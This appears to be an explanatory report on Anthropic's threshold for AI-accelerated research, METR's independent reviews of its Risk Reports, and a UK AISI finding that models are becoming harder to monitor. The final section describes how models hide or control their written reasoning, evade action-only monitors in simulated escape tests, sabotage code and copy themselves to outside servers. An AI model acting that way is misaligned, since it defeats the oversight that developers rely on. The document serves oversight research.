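Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Progress compounds, so if a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective. If a Risk Report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must submit the report to an independent reviewer.

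METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support the conclusion about automated research in its previous report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

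In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

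The equivalent of two and a half METR employees then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked from about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

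METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the rate has doubled, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

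These ranges are too wide to tell whether the true figure in July was above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The dispute was therefore less about the danger than about how Anthropic described an uncertain figure close to the threshold. A company in that position has a reason to favor the lower estimate. A safer rule would apply the stricter duties once the plausible range includes the threshold.

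Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. The policy covers both expected and observed progress, so the filing does not strictly contradict the August report. But the threshold was meant as an early warning, and Anthropic declared it crossed only after an outsider had gone through the data.

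METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

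A lighter review in October had worse terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In that section, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto makes even an honest favourable review less convincing, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

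### Models that are harder to monitor

Approving a model for internal use is easier to defend if the company can detect misbehavior. Developers usually use a second AI model to monitor the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor can detect a plan to disable a test, for example, before the first model carries it out.

On 2 December 2026 the UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that monitoring models through their written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Its tests of models before release indicate that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute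 thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties relevant to monitoring are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The models in the escape tests were following instructions, so the results measure their abilities rather than their inclinations. Ability still matters for a sign-off, because the approver relies on the monitor in case the model's inclinations turn out to be bad. A monitor's success rate is also specific to the model it was tested on. If it caught 95% of planted sabotage by last spring's model, that figure may be badly out of date in a safety case for the new one.

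Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for anything suspicious, including behaviour by its own staff. It has already extended monitoring to most internal use of its agents. Much of that monitoring happens after the agent has acted. If somebody reads the alert in time, the company can roll back sabotaged code, but it can't retrieve a model that an agent has already copied to an outside server.
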